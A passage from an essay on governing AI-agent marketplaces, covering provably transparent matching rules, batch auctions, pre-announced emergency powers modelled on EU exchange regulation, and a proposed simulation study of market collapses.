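In *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026) argue that designers should look for wider failures in a market's rules before they study the agents. The "market core" is their term for the rules that decide how orders enter, which orders have priority and which orders match. They say these rules should be transparent, meaning explicit and mathematically defined, so that people can reason about everything the rules allow.

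Simulation alone isn't enough because it tests only some of the possible sequences of events. Ten messages can arrive in more than 3.6 million sequences, so 1,000 simulated runs would cover less than 0.03% of them. A proof can cover them all and could establish, for example, that no order ever overtakes one with higher priority. Inverso and colleagues cite a white paper that uses the SEC's fine against UBS as a case study. UBS's dark pool would have failed a check that nobody could jump the queue for a fraction of a cent.

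They also discuss frequent batch auctions, which address the race to answer first by grouping all orders that arrive within a short interval and treating them as simultaneous. An agent marketplace could collect offers for ten seconds and then show them to the buyer's agent together, in random order. A seller would gain nothing by answering in one second instead of nine, but every buyer would have to wait.

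Inverso and colleagues acknowledge some of the argument's limits. A proof about the rules can't guarantee that agents will behave sensibly under them, and properties such as stability depend on both the rules and the agents' behaviour. The paper sets out a position and doesn't test it with AI agents. A ranking produced by an AI model is also much harder to analyse than a formula, because the model has no short list of rules to examine. A platform that uses such a model could still impose a simple, provable limit on its rankings, such as a cap on how much any seller's share of top placements can change in an hour.

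A confidential inspector could also do this analysis, but publishing the core lets many more people look for mistakes, including the sellers those mistakes would hurt.

### Emergency powers

No proof covers an attack that nobody foresaw, so a platform may still have to act before it can explain why. But it can announce in advance that it has this discretion and which actions it may take.

EU law already takes this approach to share trading. Under the rules reproduced by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, an exchange must be able to halt trading in an emergency and, in exceptional cases, cancel or change completed trades. It must publish the principles behind its main limits and the circumstances that lead to a halt. It must also report the limits themselves to its national regulator.

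In 2025 ESMA proposed that an exchange which may change its limits during turmoil should say so beforehand, so that traders know a change could take effect before it appears on the website. It dropped a plan to make exchanges publish each year how often halts occurred, after several firms warned that details could mislead the public or help manipulators. Regulators would get information on the halts instead. The Vienna Stock Exchange's *Volatility interruption* page, for example, gives a range of limits for each group of securities, withholds the exact limit for each security, and states that the exchange can adjust the limits at any time.

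An agent marketplace could write similar powers into its public rules:

1. The platform may use them only for listed reasons, such as fraud, a technical fault or an attack on buyers' agents.
2. It may suspend a seller, return to an earlier ranking or slow down orders, but it may not promote its own products.
3. It sends every agent a machine-readable notice that emergency measures are in force, without naming the target.
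4. The measures end after 24 hours unless an outside inspector approves an extension.
5. The platform gives affected sellers its reasons within a few days, and publishes an account once the danger has passed.

The notice would remove much of the confusion that makes an undisclosed change dangerous. A seller's agent that has been told of an emergency has less reason to slash its prices. But the notice would also alert an attacker that the platform has noticed something, and some agents might treat it as a signal to leave. Without the time limit, a platform could call any profitable adjustment an emergency and keep it, much as Barclays kept its private exceptions.

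Returning to an earlier ranking is safer than inventing a new one under pressure, but it can move just as many orders as the original change. For seller X, an instant reversal would shift the 12 points again. The platform should reverse the change in steps unless buyers are losing money quickly.

### A direct test

Researchers could compare the approaches by adding repeated rounds, learning and limited stock to Magentic Marketplace. They would make the same ranking change in identical markets under four conditions: a week's notice, no notice, no notice but a later explanation, and announced emergency powers. Some markets would run entirely on one model, some would have 60% of buyers on it, and others would divide buyers evenly among five models. Other runs would replace the ranking change with a software fault or an attack, to test whether agents could distinguish these from a ranking change.

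Researchers should mainly measure how often a market collapses, for example when successful purchases stay below half their usual number for several rounds. Average performance could hide these collapses, because a market that usually works slightly better may also fail completely more often. Researchers should also record how long recovery takes and how many sellers don't survive.

Researchers need many runs to study rare failures. To tell a 5% chance of collapse from a 10% chance, they would need about 440 markets under each condition, by the rule of thumb used earlier for test searches. Bansal and colleagues ran each experiment five times and Liu and colleagues ten, which is enough to detect a large shift in ordinary trade but not a rare collapse.

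A real platform could then run a staged trial. It would file the plan with an inspector, then randomly assign whole product categories to receive a harmless ranking change with or without notice. Each change would apply to 1% of searches, then 10%, then all of them. The platform would stop a change if late deliveries or failed purchases passed a limit set in advance.

The early stages could be falsely reassuring. At 1% of searches, seller X would receive only 12 extra orders a day and ship them all on time. In the example, problems begin above 500 extra orders, so the platform would have to check each seller's capacity, as well as its results so far, before moving to the next stage.
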